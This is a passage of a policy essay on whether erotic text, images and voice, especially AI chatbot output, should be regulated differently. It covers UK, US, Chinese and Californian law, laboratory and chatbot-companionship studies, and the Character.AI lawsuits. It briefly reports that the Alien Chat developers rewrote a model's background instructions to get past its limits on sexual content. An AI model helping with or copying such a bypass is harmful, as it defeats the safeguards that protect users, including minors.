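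That ruling protects satire of public figures and leaves more room for claims by private people. But a schoolteacher who finds an explicit story about herself online would still have to identify its author and pay for a lawsuit, and she might lose if the author had labelled it fiction. Harassment law helps with repeated or targeted conduct, such as sending her the story every week. In England, a civil or criminal harassment case normally needs at least two incidents, so a single post may not be enough.

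Victims of fake pictures get faster help than the subjects of defamatory stories but do not always have better rights. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act lets them demand a picture's removal within 48 hours. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* points out that the Act gives them no express right to sue, and that courts have not settled whether a 2022 law that lets victims of genuine intimate images sue also covers digital forgeries. They may therefore not be able to claim damages under federal law. The subject of a defamatory story can claim damages but has no similar right to quick removal.

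Extending the 48-hour rule to text would be dangerous. A person who writes about being sexually assaulted and names the attacker has published a sexual description of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Memoirs, court reports and journalism do this too. The same problem rarely arises with realistic fake pictures, because survivors and reporters seldom need to make them.

The American removal process would make the danger worse. A request needs only a signature, contact details, the location of the material and a brief statement of good-faith belief that the subject did not consent. Platforms face no liability for removing material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, but can face heavy penalties for leaving it up. If the process covered text, a man accused of rape could have the accusation removed by saying, truthfully, that he never consented to its publication.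 Few platforms would investigate his claim within two days.

This objection would hold even if explicit stories hurt people as much as pictures do, and it is a better reason for separate rules than the belief that words are harmless. It applies less to an AI company deciding what its model will write, because refusing to write an explicit story about a named classmate does not delete anyone's testimony. The company does need to distinguish that request from a survivor's request for help with a police statement, which may contain many of the same words.

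## Do pictures and voices affect people more than words do?

A sexual scene between two invented adults harms no performer and humiliates no real person. A company or legislature that allows the scene as a story but not as a picture or recording therefore has to justify the difference by its effect on the person who asked for it. The Williams Committee and the 1986 Commission on Pornography both believed that pictures affect people more directly than words do, but the 1986 Commission cited no experiment to support this.

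The belief that pictures and voices affect people more than words do combines three claims that the law seldom separates. Pictures or voices might arouse people more strongly while they watch or listen. They might do more lasting harm, for example by changing how someone thinks about women. They might also make people more attached to the system that produces them. These effects need not occur together, since someone might find a film very arousing but suffer no lasting harm, or come to depend on a chatbot that they never found arousing.

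### The claim that pornography bypasses thought

The American law professor Frederick Schauer set out an influential academic version of the claim in *Speech and Speech* (1979). Critics had accused the Supreme Court of placing obscenity outside the First Amendment without weighing its value against the state's reasons for banning it. Schauer replied that the word "speech" in the Constitution takes its meaning from the purposes of the First Amendment. He argued that some obscene material is not speech in that sense because it works as a substitute for a sexual act and communicates nothing. He thought that isolating this material also helped protect speech at the edges of the First Amendment. He later sat on the 1986 commission.

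The philosopher David Estlund, who set out to answer Schauer, restates the argument with an example. If the First Amendment does not cover a man's visit to a prostitute only to watch her, why should it cover a video with similar content that he uses for the same purpose? Other versions compare pornography to a vibrator. Estlund notes that people who accept the argument do not need to show that pornography is harmful or obscene.

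The argument gives weaker support for treating pictures and words differently than it first seems to, because it depends on how people use the material, and they use erotic stories for the same purpose as erotic films. The comparison with visiting a prostitute makes video seem special only because both involve watching a real person. A generated picture shows no real person, so a vibrator is the better comparison, and it applies equally well to a story that a chatbot writes to order. The argument could also exclude dance music, horror films and much other art that works on people's feelings more than it states ideas, yet few people would deny these works free speech protection.

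The feminist lawyer Catharine MacKinnon also saw pornography as a kind of act, but one that affects women as well as the person who uses it. Tobiason cites her 1984 article *Not a Moral Issue*, which contrasts the "male morality" of obscenity law with a political, feminist critique. In her view, the problem with pornography is its effect on women's position in society, whether or not anyone finds it offensive.

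This view also applies to text. MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a local ordinance that treated pornography as a form of sex discrimination. It defined pornography as the graphic, sexually explicit subordination of women, "whether in pictures or in words", according to *Regulation of Hate Speech and Pornography after RAV*. The Seventh Circuit struck the ordinance down for discriminating by viewpoint, because it made explicit material unlawful if it portrayed women as subordinate but not if it portrayed them as equals. The same objection would have applied to an ordinance that covered only pictures.

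Adler (2014) criticises the law's distrust of images in *The First Amendment and the Second Commandment*. She argues that American free-speech law consistently prefers text to images and that judges almost never acknowledge this. Chief Justice Burger's remark in *Kaplan* about the preferred place of books is a rare exception. She compares this preference to the biblical ban on graven images and to the destruction of religious pictures by believers who thought images had magic powers or could not be told apart from what they represented.

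Adler's comparison does not show that judges are wrong about pictures, because a belief with superstitious origins can still be true. A photograph does have a link to its subject that a description lacks. Her criticism applies better to generated pictures. Someone who objects to a picture of two invented adults as though real people had been used to make it is confusing an image with what it represents. The picture might still affect its viewer more strongly than a story would, but only experiments can settle that.

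### Arousal in the laboratory

Sex researchers have compared media for decades, partly because they need to know which material will work in an experiment. They usually ask volunteers to rate their arousal, and many also use sensors to measure physical responses such as genital blood flow. In 1988 Julien and Over compared men's responses to film, slides, spoken text, written text and fantasy. *Selecting Films For Sex Research* cites their study among several that found erotic films more arousing than stories, slides or instructions to fantasise. *A comparison of male heterosexual and male homosexual patterns of sexual arousal* (Sakheim, Barlow and colleagues, 1985) also found that films produced the most arousal, based on both self-reports and physical measurements. *Expressions of consent and pleasure*, a more recent paper on film clips made for research, calls the evidence for film's advantage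 compelling and adds that explicit material is more arousing than romantic material.

These summaries are therefore good evidence that film arouses people more than still images, stories or fantasy do. This is a reason to treat video differently from everything else, but not much of a reason to forbid a still picture while allowing a story with the same content. The comparisons don't show which feature of film matters, since it differs from text in several ways at once. It moves, usually has sound and sets its own pace. Film could also rank first consistently even if its advantage were small. Without knowing the size of the gap, a legislator cannot tell whether switching from text to film matters more than switching from a dull story to a good one.

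The laboratory work also gives some reason to doubt that people respond to pictures without thinking. *Selecting Films For Sex Research* examined what predicted how aroused people felt while watching. For men, the predictors included how interested they felt, whether they imagined themselves taking part and whether they watched as an observer. For women, only imagining themselves taking part contributed once the researchers considered all the factors together. The women's response to a film therefore depended on a mental effort much like the one readers make with a story.

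Researchers know less about sound. *Auditory Cues Alter the Magnitude and Valence of Subjective Sexual Arousal* notes that few studies have examined its role, although experimenters have used panting and spoken expressions of pleasure to arouse both men and women. In one earlier study it cites, including such sounds in the first two minutes of an erotic video made no difference to women's vaginal blood flow. According to the paper's title, sound changed how much arousal people felt and how pleasant it was. Neither finding shows whether a voice reading a story aloud arouses people more than the same story on a page.

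Arousal is also a poor measure of harm. *Distinct Emotional and Cardiac Responses to Audio Erotica between Genders* describes reactions to erotic material that range from pleasure to shame and disgust. Among the negative reactions, women most often report shame or embarrassment. The paper says that men's physical responses match their reported feelings more closely than women's do, so a sensor could register a strong response in a woman who feels little desire or dislikes what she is hearing. An adult who asks for an erotic story presumably wants to be aroused, so a stronger effect may only mean that the story worked as intended.

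The samples limit the conclusions too. Julien and Over tested only men, as did Sakheim and colleagues. *Sexual arousal and desire* (2012) included 128 women and 98 men and randomly assigned them to an erotic story, a fantasy, imagining and writing about a sexual encounter, or a neutral task, but none of these involved pictures. People who volunteer for experiments on sexual arousal are probably more comfortable with sexual material than most people. Researchers could not ethically test children, the group that most worries lawmakers.

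Blind people are another group that researchers and rule-makers tend to overlook. *Audio Described vs. Audiovisual Porn* compared two versions of two six-minute scenes, using visually impaired and sighted participants. One version had pictures and sound, and the other had the original soundtrack with a spoken description that professional describers recorded in a neutral tone. The researchers measured heart rate, engagement and cortisol, a stress hormone. The design is a useful model for testing AI voices because it keeps the scene the same while changing how people receive it. Allowing erotic text but forbidding erotic audio would also be strange for blind users, because their screen readers already turn text into speech.

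### Does video change minds more than text?

Arousal fades quickly, so showing lasting harm requires evidence of something that persists, such as a changed attitude. Long experiments on whether pornography makes people more hostile to women are hard to run, and research on the link between abuse images and offending is inconclusive. Persuasion researchers have measured something closer to lasting influence, but not with sexual material.

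The most useful comparison is *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans. The experiments used 48 political advertisements and 24 YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the video, read a detailed transcript that described the important visual cues, or see nothing. They were then asked whether they believed that the events had really happened and whether they agreed with the message.

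People who watched the video were more likely to believe in the events, by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) The effect on agreement was much smaller, at 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, which moves an average person to about the 53rd or 54th percentile. Video had almost no advantage in making people want to learn more. Across individual messages, video's largest advantage in changing attitudes was smaller than its smallest advantage in making events believable.

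Reading the transcripts changed attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, which is about as much as video added beyond the text. Wittenberg and colleagues think they may have overestimated video's advantage, because a transcript is usually duller than an article written to persuade. The belief results matter for sexual deepfakes, but much less for a scene with invented characters, which nobody presents as real.

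Most viewers know that a political advertisement is meant to change their minds and may resist it, while someone watching pornography may pick up an attitude without noticing. Wittenberg and colleagues measured responses immediately after single messages, so they could not test the effect of years of exposure. Their results are still evidence against the assumption that a vivid medium must change attitudes much more than a dull one.

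Text could even affect people more than video does. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos* mentions earlier findings that video had smaller effects than text. One suggested explanation is that readers have to keep imagining events, while viewers process pictures more automatically. The 1986 commissioners treated the effort of reading as a reason to be lenient toward text, but if that effort makes a message more memorable, it could also be a reason for concern. There is too little evidence to support either conclusion.

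Conversation may matter more than whether a message comes as text, images or voice. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems persuaded people better than expert humans did in typed conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. The effects faded substantially within months, whether the persuader was an AI or a human. The paper also cites recent large studies that found only a small advantage for video over text in political messages.

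Researchers have barely begun to test persuasion by synthetic voices. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that AI persuaded people in both text and audio. The audio group had only 24 people, who also saw a transcript during the conversation. The result shows that a talking AI can persuade people, but not that the voice added anything to the words on the screen.

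### Chatbots that speak

A chatbot with a voice might affect people mainly by seeming like company. A warm voice that pauses and laughs could make users feel close to the system in a way that typed messages don't, and people who feel close to it might see less of their friends. If so, a stricter rule for voice would make sense even if voice were no more arousing than text.

The best test so far is a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants and the chatbot exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 300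 per participant. The researchers compared loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

None of the assigned conditions significantly affected any of the four outcomes. An early version of the paper described voice as helpful compared with text at low levels of use, with the advantage fading among heavy users. News reports repeated this, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects from the conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whether they typed or talked. Those who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it tended to be more dependent on it.

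With about 330 people in each mode, the trial would probably have detected a large difference between text and voice, but it could have missed a small one. The link with heavy use is harder to interpret because the researchers did not assign people to use the chatbot more, and lonely people may talk to it for longer. 404 Media describes a survey that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later use, though both effects were small.

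The trial's final analysis also left out many of the 2,539 people enrolled, because they missed daily tasks, hardly used the chatbot or skipped surveys, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). The people who remained were willing to follow instructions for a month, and nearly 70 percent of them had never used ChatGPT's voice mode. Someone who seeks out a talking companion and uses it for hours every night may respond differently.

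Shi and colleagues also used the trial's data to study whether people wanted to discuss personal matters with an AI. The share who wanted this rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent over the month, while the share who wanted to discuss personal matters with a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 percent. People could choose both. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among participants who had personal conversations and by 9.5 points among those who had open-ended ones, but barely changed among those who had non-personal ones.

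Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that the subject of a conversation can change whom people want to confide in. People whose chatbots expressed more affection or empathy also shifted their preference further towards AI, but this is only a correlation, and users who confide more probably receive more sympathy. Shi and colleagues recorded stated preferences, not whether anyone stopped calling a friend.

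Text alone can have this effect. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes typing about an emotional experience, either with an AI or with a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to the stranger. The difference appeared whether or not people had wanted an AI at the start. A rule that restricts voice because it might encourage attachment would not address attachment encouraged by text.

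Other trials mostly test whether chatbots ease loneliness and provide little evidence on how the effects of text, images and voice differ. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), researchers asked 296 first-semester university students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal each day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Both the student and the chatbot sent text, so the difference came from who was replying, not the medium.

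*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games among 183 people over three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is a reason not to treat every regular habit with a chatbot as addiction. But the researchers assigned people to the chatbot, and someone who chooses a companion may form a stronger habit.

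*Future You* (2025) compared text, voice and avatar versions of an AI that played a person's future self. Engagement, trust and persuasion did not differ significantly between the versions, but the analysis covered only about 90 people in four groups, so it could have missed small or moderate differences.

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment with 350 students that compared a text chatbot with one in augmented reality, which places a digital figure in the user's surroundings. Students in the augmented reality group felt closer to an emotionally skilled chatbot and were less interested in socialising offline. However, they had only watched a demonstration and imagined the chatbot sitting beside them, so the experiment shows what people expect from a lifelike companion. The results could be different after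 a month of real use.

### What is missing on AI-made erotica

The arousal experiments measured short-term responses to erotic films, stories or fantasies, and the researchers usually chose the material. A generative model can write a story for one reader, use the details that reader likes and change the story when asked. *Selecting Films For Sex Research* found that the way researchers select films affects how much arousal men and women report. A made-to-order story might therefore close some of the gap in arousal between stories and film, though made-to-order video might widen it again.

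The chatbot trials studied attachment but were not designed to test sexual conversation. An erotic companion combines arousal with a partner that remembers the user, and each may strengthen the other's effect. But people may also use such a product briefly and for a single purpose, as many use pornography, and become less attached to it than to a chatbot they talk to about their problems.

To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign adults who want such material to receive the same scenes as text, spoken audio, still images or video for several months. Some would get fixed scenes and others would shape their own, which would separate the effect of the medium from that of personalisation. The researchers would measure arousal, attitudes to sex and to real partners, time spent, and how hard people found it to stop. They would also need to follow people after access ended, because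 a stronger reaction on the first day is weak evidence of harm a year later.

Companies are best placed to collect some of this evidence. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Data on that scale can show how habits develop, but they can't isolate the effect of voice, because people who choose voice differ from people who choose text. A company that introduced erotic audio gradually could offer it first to a random group of the adults who asked for it, then compare them with those still waiting. Outside researchers would need to check the results, since the company would profit from finding no harm.

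No trial of this kind could include teenagers, although much of the public concern is about them, so rules for minors will have to rely on weaker evidence and on judgements about how much risk is acceptable.

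## Should text stay exempt when a chatbot writes it in conversation?

The judges and commissioners who favoured leniency toward sexual writing were thinking of books. A book has an author, a publisher who chose to print it, and a fixed length. Every buyer gets the same text, which police officers, critics and jurors can read before they argue about it. An erotic chatbot writes each reply for one reader, based on what that reader has just typed, and continues for as long as the reader does.

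Under both the Miller test and Britain's 1959 Act, courts judge a work as a whole. This protects a serious novel that has a few explicit pages, but it fits chatbot conversations badly because it is hard to say what the whole of a chat is. A court could choose a single reply, one evening's conversation, or a year of messages between a user and the same character. A passage that looks pornographic on its own might be a small part of a long and mostly chaste story.

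The argument that text should be exempt because it helps people exchange ideas is also less clear when no person wrote the words, although the user often supplies the plot and may be drafting serious fiction. Other older reasons for exempting text still hold, since nobody poses for a chatbot's sentences and a passer-by cannot overhear them. The claim that reading takes effort is weaker, because replies are often only a few lines long and the user is waiting for each one.

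The change matters most for children. A fourteen-year-old who finds an explicit novel reads something written for adults in general. A chatbot can use the teenager's name, ask what they like and continue the scene after they mention school. The nearest human equivalent is a stranger who sends sexual messages. Under English law, it has been an offence since 2017 for an adult to communicate sexually with a child under 16 for the adult's own sexual gratification, and this covers text as well as pictures. A chatbot cannot commit this offence, and the company that runs it is unlikely to have the necessary motive.

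Eight in 10 UK children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and both groups turn to them for companionship (Ofcom, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). In Ofcom research published in May, 11 percent of children said they had used AI as a friend or someone to talk to, according to *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a log of developments by the law firm Reed Smith. These figures don't show how many children have had sexual conversations with chatbots.

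Conversation also makes some protections easier. Unlike a printed novel, a chatbot can stop, change the subject or require proof of age in the middle of a scene.

### A website that only sends words

A website could offer British users an erotic role-play chatbot that replies only in typed words, and have no forum, web search or way to share a chat. Ofcom's explanation of the law is slightly unclear about such a site, because it treats a chatbot as unregulated only if, among other things, the bot "cannot generate pornographic content", and this one can. But the age-check duty in Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* does not apply to content that "consists only of text", so the site can admit a twelve-year-old without breaching Part 5.

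If the operator then lets the character send nude pictures, Part 5 applies and the site needs highly effective age checks. The operator must also keep a written record of how the checks work and how it considered users' privacy, and publish a summary. However, the duty to keep children out covers only the pictures, because section 81 applies to "regulated provider pornographic content" and the typed messages still fall outside that term. On a literal reading, the operator could put the age check in front of the pictures and leave the conversation open to everyone. Most companies would probably find it simpler to check every user on arrival, so adding pictures could also protect children from the text.

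Section 79 is also unclear on portraits, because it allows for emojis and harmless GIFs alongside text but does not mention still pictures. If a fully clothed portrait of the character appears beside each explicit message, a lawyer could argue that the content no longer consists only of text. The operator would reply that the portrait is a separate item.

Some sites let users design characters and offer them to other users. These sites count as user-to-user services, like social networks, and must protect children from pornography under section 12 of the Act. Section 61 exempts text from this duty too. Text-only services therefore have an advantage over services with pictures under either set of duties.

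### The Novi investigation

In January 2026 Ofcom opened a case that could have clarified how the Act applies to companion chatbots. Novi Ltd runs Joi.com, where people talk to AI characters. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) put the site's audience in late 2025 at nearly 6.5 million people a month worldwide, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) raises concerns that the company might not have had highly effective age checks and might not have assessed and recorded whether children could use the service.

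Ofcom relied on sections 12 and 36, which apply to user-to-user services, and not on Part 5. But a private chat with a bot may not be user-generated content. Ofcom had said in November 2024 that when users build chatbots and make them available to others, the text, images and videos the bots create are user-generated content. Rei-Anderson (2026) questions this in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*. The Act defines such content as something another user may encounter through the service, and a reply in a private chat normally has one reader.

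The question is unresolved. After Novi introduced age checks, Ofcom closed the case on 31 July 2026 without deciding whether the company had broken the law. Reed Smith reports that Ofcom no longer considered enforcement an administrative priority. Closing the case was reasonable, since the checks were in place, but other companies can still argue that their private chats are outside the Act. A company whose characters communicate only in text could add that section 61 exempts their words even if the Act covers the chats.

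Ofcom had an easier case against Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nudes from ordinary photographs, because the site produced pictures and the text exemption did not apply. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* shows that it used section 81, in Part 5. Ofcom fined the company £50,000 for having no highly effective age checks, after taking into account the company's decision to withdraw the site from UK users.

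### What followed the February promise

On 16 February 2026, after the Grok scandal, the British government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Two Acts that became law at the end of April gave ministers powers to make rules for chatbots later, but neither removed the exemption for text.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI to commit certain serious offences. They may write different rules for different kinds of tool, so they could treat an image generator more strictly than a text bot. They must report progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have produced draft regulations first. On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on using the power, which covers image, video and audio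 generators as well as chatbots. According to the UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), regulations will follow in 2027.

This power will do little about erotic text, because explicit writing about adults is usually legal. A duty to prevent illegal content would not require a chatbot to withhold it from a child. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) makes the same criticism about other dangerous but legal output, such as some material on self-harm.

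The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* matters more here because it lets ministers require internet services to keep children under a chosen age away from a whole service or particular features, to protect them from a risk of harm. The power applies to words and pictures alike. Ministers could use it to close the words-only website to children without amending section 79.

The UK government has said it will restrict children's access to sexual chatbot content, but has described the plan in different ways. The summary in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026) says that under-18s will lose access to chatbots that "primarily offer sexualised content", and that all other chatbots will have to withhold from children any feature that would "enable" explicit content or sexual role-play. The minister's foreword to the same document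 refers only to features "specifically designed" for sexually explicit interaction. When announcing the plan, the minister also referred to chatbots that primarily offer "sexual or romantic role-play", according to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026).

These differences would matter in practice. If a general assistant with no erotic mode plays along when a teenager starts a sexual scene, it has a feature that enables such content but may have none designed for it. A companion chatbot that only says loving things is romantic but not sexualised. The regulations will have to choose between these versions.

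The regulations are not due soon. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in July that the first regulations would cover the ban on social media for under-16s, which it expects to start in spring 2027, and that others would follow within a year. In October Ofcom decided not to recommend adding chatbot content to the Act's list of material harmful to children, because new legislation might deal with it. Until ministers use their powers, the words-only website can keep operating without age checks.

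### California, Texas and Shanghai

Legislators and prosecutors elsewhere have already applied rules to sexual conversations with chatbots, but they have distinguished between text and images in different ways.

California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot "producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct" or directly stating that the minor should engage in such conduct.

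The law thus covers every explicit picture, but it covers explicit text only when the chatbot tells a minor to do something sexual. A chatbot that narrates a long sexual scene between its character and a teenager's character may not breach the standard, as long as it never tells the teenager to act. Spoken descriptions are treated like typed ones, since neither is visual. Other state laws on giving sexual material to minors might still apply. The duty also depends on what the operator knows, so a company that never asks for a user's age has fewer obligations than one that checks.

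The narrow wording on speech may have a justification. Telling a child to engage in sexual conduct resembles solicitation, which the First Amendment does not protect, while a ban on all sexual descriptions could cover a chatbot's answers to a teenager's questions about sex. But legislators could also have covered sexual role-play with minors without restricting information about sex.

Texas regulates text directly. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans intentionally developing or distributing a system that engages in "text-based conversations" that simulate or describe sexual conduct while imitating a child under 18. The ban applies whatever the user's age. A separate clause covers systems whose sole purpose is to produce abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give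 the company 60 days to fix the problem.

The clause mentions typed conversation but not speech, which reverses the usual pattern. A company could therefore argue that a voice bot playing a child falls outside it, though Texas can hardly have intended that. The clause also raises a constitutional question that no court seems to have answered. American prosecutors have convicted people over stories about child abuse, but only by proving obscenity, and the Texas clause requires no such proof. Its defenders could say that it regulates the sale of a product and punishes no one for reading or writing.

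The harshest outcome so far came in China, where two developers ran Alien Chat, a companion app with about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying. The app used an existing language model, and prosecutors said the developers had rewritten its background instructions to get round the model's limits on sexual content. Investigators sampled the chats of 150 paying users and classed about 3,600 of some 12,000 exchanges as obscene. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both men of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. They appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026.

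Chinese criminal law treats obscene text and pictures alike, though it excludes medical works and literature of artistic value, so the main dispute was about the conversations. The defence argued that the developers wanted the characters to seem more human, that users had steered the chats, and that each exchange was private. Prosecutors treated the developers as the producers of everything the app wrote. If a court accepts the prosecutors' view, a company can be criminally liable for text that it never saw and that only the user read. That is less harsh in this case because the evidence about the rewritten instructions suggests that the developers wanted sexual output. The same punishment would be much harder to justify for a company whose users had evaded its safeguards.

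### The lawsuits against Character.AI

In the United States, parents have mainly relied on ordinary injury law. Character.AI lets people talk to characters that its users create. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She said he had become dependent on the service and its characters had engaged him in sexual conversations. Two Texas families sued that December, and one said the service had exposed their daughter to sexualised exchanges from the age of nine. The conversations were mostly typed, so a rule limited to pictures would not have prevented what the families described.

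The company argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations.

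This approach mostly avoids the question of whether text, images and voice should be treated differently. A parent who complains about missing age checks has the same case whether the character typed, talked or sent pictures. But lawsuits come after the harm, and families must prove what caused it, which is especially hard when a child had other problems. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with families in several states. No jury decided whether the conversations caused the injuries, and no appeals court reviewed the judge's view of speech.

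In November 2025, amid the lawsuits, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued the company over the risks to minors, so public enforcement continued after the families settled.

### Does *Paxton* support age checks for text?

An American law that required age checks for erotic chatbots would face a constitutional challenge. The main precedent is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law by six votes to three. The law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults, for example with government identification, if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. "Harmful to minors" means roughly that the material would be obscene under the Miller test with each condition applied with minors in mind, so it covers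 much that adults have a right to see.

Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that states may keep this material from children, and that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it. In his view, adults have no right to avoid proving their age, so the law burdened their speech only incidentally. Texas therefore had to meet only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a law serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that strict scrutiny should apply because the law restricted adults' access to protected speech based on its content, though she thought Texas might pass even that test.

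The companies in the case mostly dealt in video and pictures, and the justices did not have to rule on a text-only service. But their reasoning extends to text fairly easily, because the idea that some material is obscene for children but not for adults has never depended on pictures. Thomas relied on *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), in which the Court upheld a conviction for selling magazines with pictures of nude women to a sixteen-year-old. The New York law also covered books and sound recordings with detailed verbal accounts of sexual conduct.

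*Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) supports the other side. The Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online, partly because it could have covered discussions of safe sex and prison rape. The Texas law is narrower because it excludes material with serious value for minors. A chatbot law would need the same exclusion for *Paxton* to support it.

The one-third threshold is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a pornographic website because a chatbot has no stock of content to count, only the replies it has given and those it could give. A service that sells erotic role-play would exceed a third by any method, while a general assistant would fall far below it, even if it wrote erotica for millions of adults. *Paxton* therefore gives good support to age checks for the erotic service, even if it produces only text, but much less to checking the age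 of every user of a general assistant.

### The cost of ending the exemption

The argument for ending Britain's exemption is that it makes a child's protection depend on whether the chatbot can send pictures. A company can avoid age checks by dropping its image feature, even though the conversation may be what holds a lonely teenager's attention. The month-long trial of ChatGPT cannot show whether such conversations harm teenagers, because it studied adults and did not test sexual chat. But an age check requires less evidence than a ban, because it still lets adults read the same material.

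The text exemption in section 79 of the Online Safety Act covers far more than chatbots. If Parliament simply deleted it, and the matching exemption for user-to-user services, the duty to check ages could reach online shops that sell erotic novels and archives where amateurs post fan fiction. Volunteers run some of these archives, and a fine like the £80,000 Ofcom imposed on First Time Videos, a pornography company, for inadequate age checks could close one. Readers would also have to show identification or scan their faces to read a story. Woodhouse (2026) notes in *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that critics already consider the Act a threat to free expression, privacy and data security.

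The reply is weaker for sexual health information. Nobody writes advice on contraception mainly to arouse readers, so it would fall outside the Act's definition of pornographic content even without the text exemption. But cautious companies may block anything close to that definition to avoid a fine, which would most hurt teenagers who are afraid to ask a parent about sex.

These objections are good reasons not to delete section 79, but they do not justify exempting erotic chatbots. Ministers could use the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act to restrict services that act as a sexual partner to the user, and leave novels and archives alone. This would reflect the difference between reading a story and taking part in a conversation. However, a child could still ask a chatbot to write one explicit story after another. Covering those stories as well would fix this, but it would treat a generated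 story more strictly than an identical one on a fan fiction site.

Rei-Anderson warns that duties on chatbots could lead providers to monitor private conversations. This danger is small for a dedicated erotic service, which can check users' ages on arrival without reading their messages, although the check itself collects personal data. Reed Smith lists four methods that Ofcom recommended in October for deciding whether someone is 16 or over: photo ID matching, digital identity services, bank checks and facial age estimation. Ofcom has serious doubts about some of the methods that infer age from other signals. Those doubts also matter for AI companies that try to predict users' ages.

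A general assistant is harder to regulate. Most of its users never ask for erotica, so an age check on arrival would burden all of them to control a small share of replies. The provider could instead refuse sexual role-play until a user proves their age. The system would then have to recognise when an innocent story has turned sexual, and distinguish a teenager's question about contraception from a request for a sexual scene.

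## Where do AI companies draw the line, and can one model hold it?

Under OpenAI's March 2026 plan, ChatGPT would write erotica for adults but refuse to produce it as images, video or voice. ChatGPT is a general assistant that adults and teenagers share, so it would have to estimate who is an adult. It would also have to recognise sexual content in every modality and stop users from turning a permitted story into a forbidden picture or recording.

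### ChatGPT's adult mode

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan on X in October 2025. In the post, which Heise's *Adult Mode* quotes, he linked the change to a fuller rollout of "age-gating" that December. Critics soon objected, including the investor Mark Cuban, who wrote that he did not see how OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough". Altman replied that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" and compared the policy to age limits on R-rated films, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*.

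In August, Altman had told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with the October announcement. The change is smaller if text is treated differently from images and voice, because an avatar has a face and usually a voice, and the later plan allowed neither in erotic chats.

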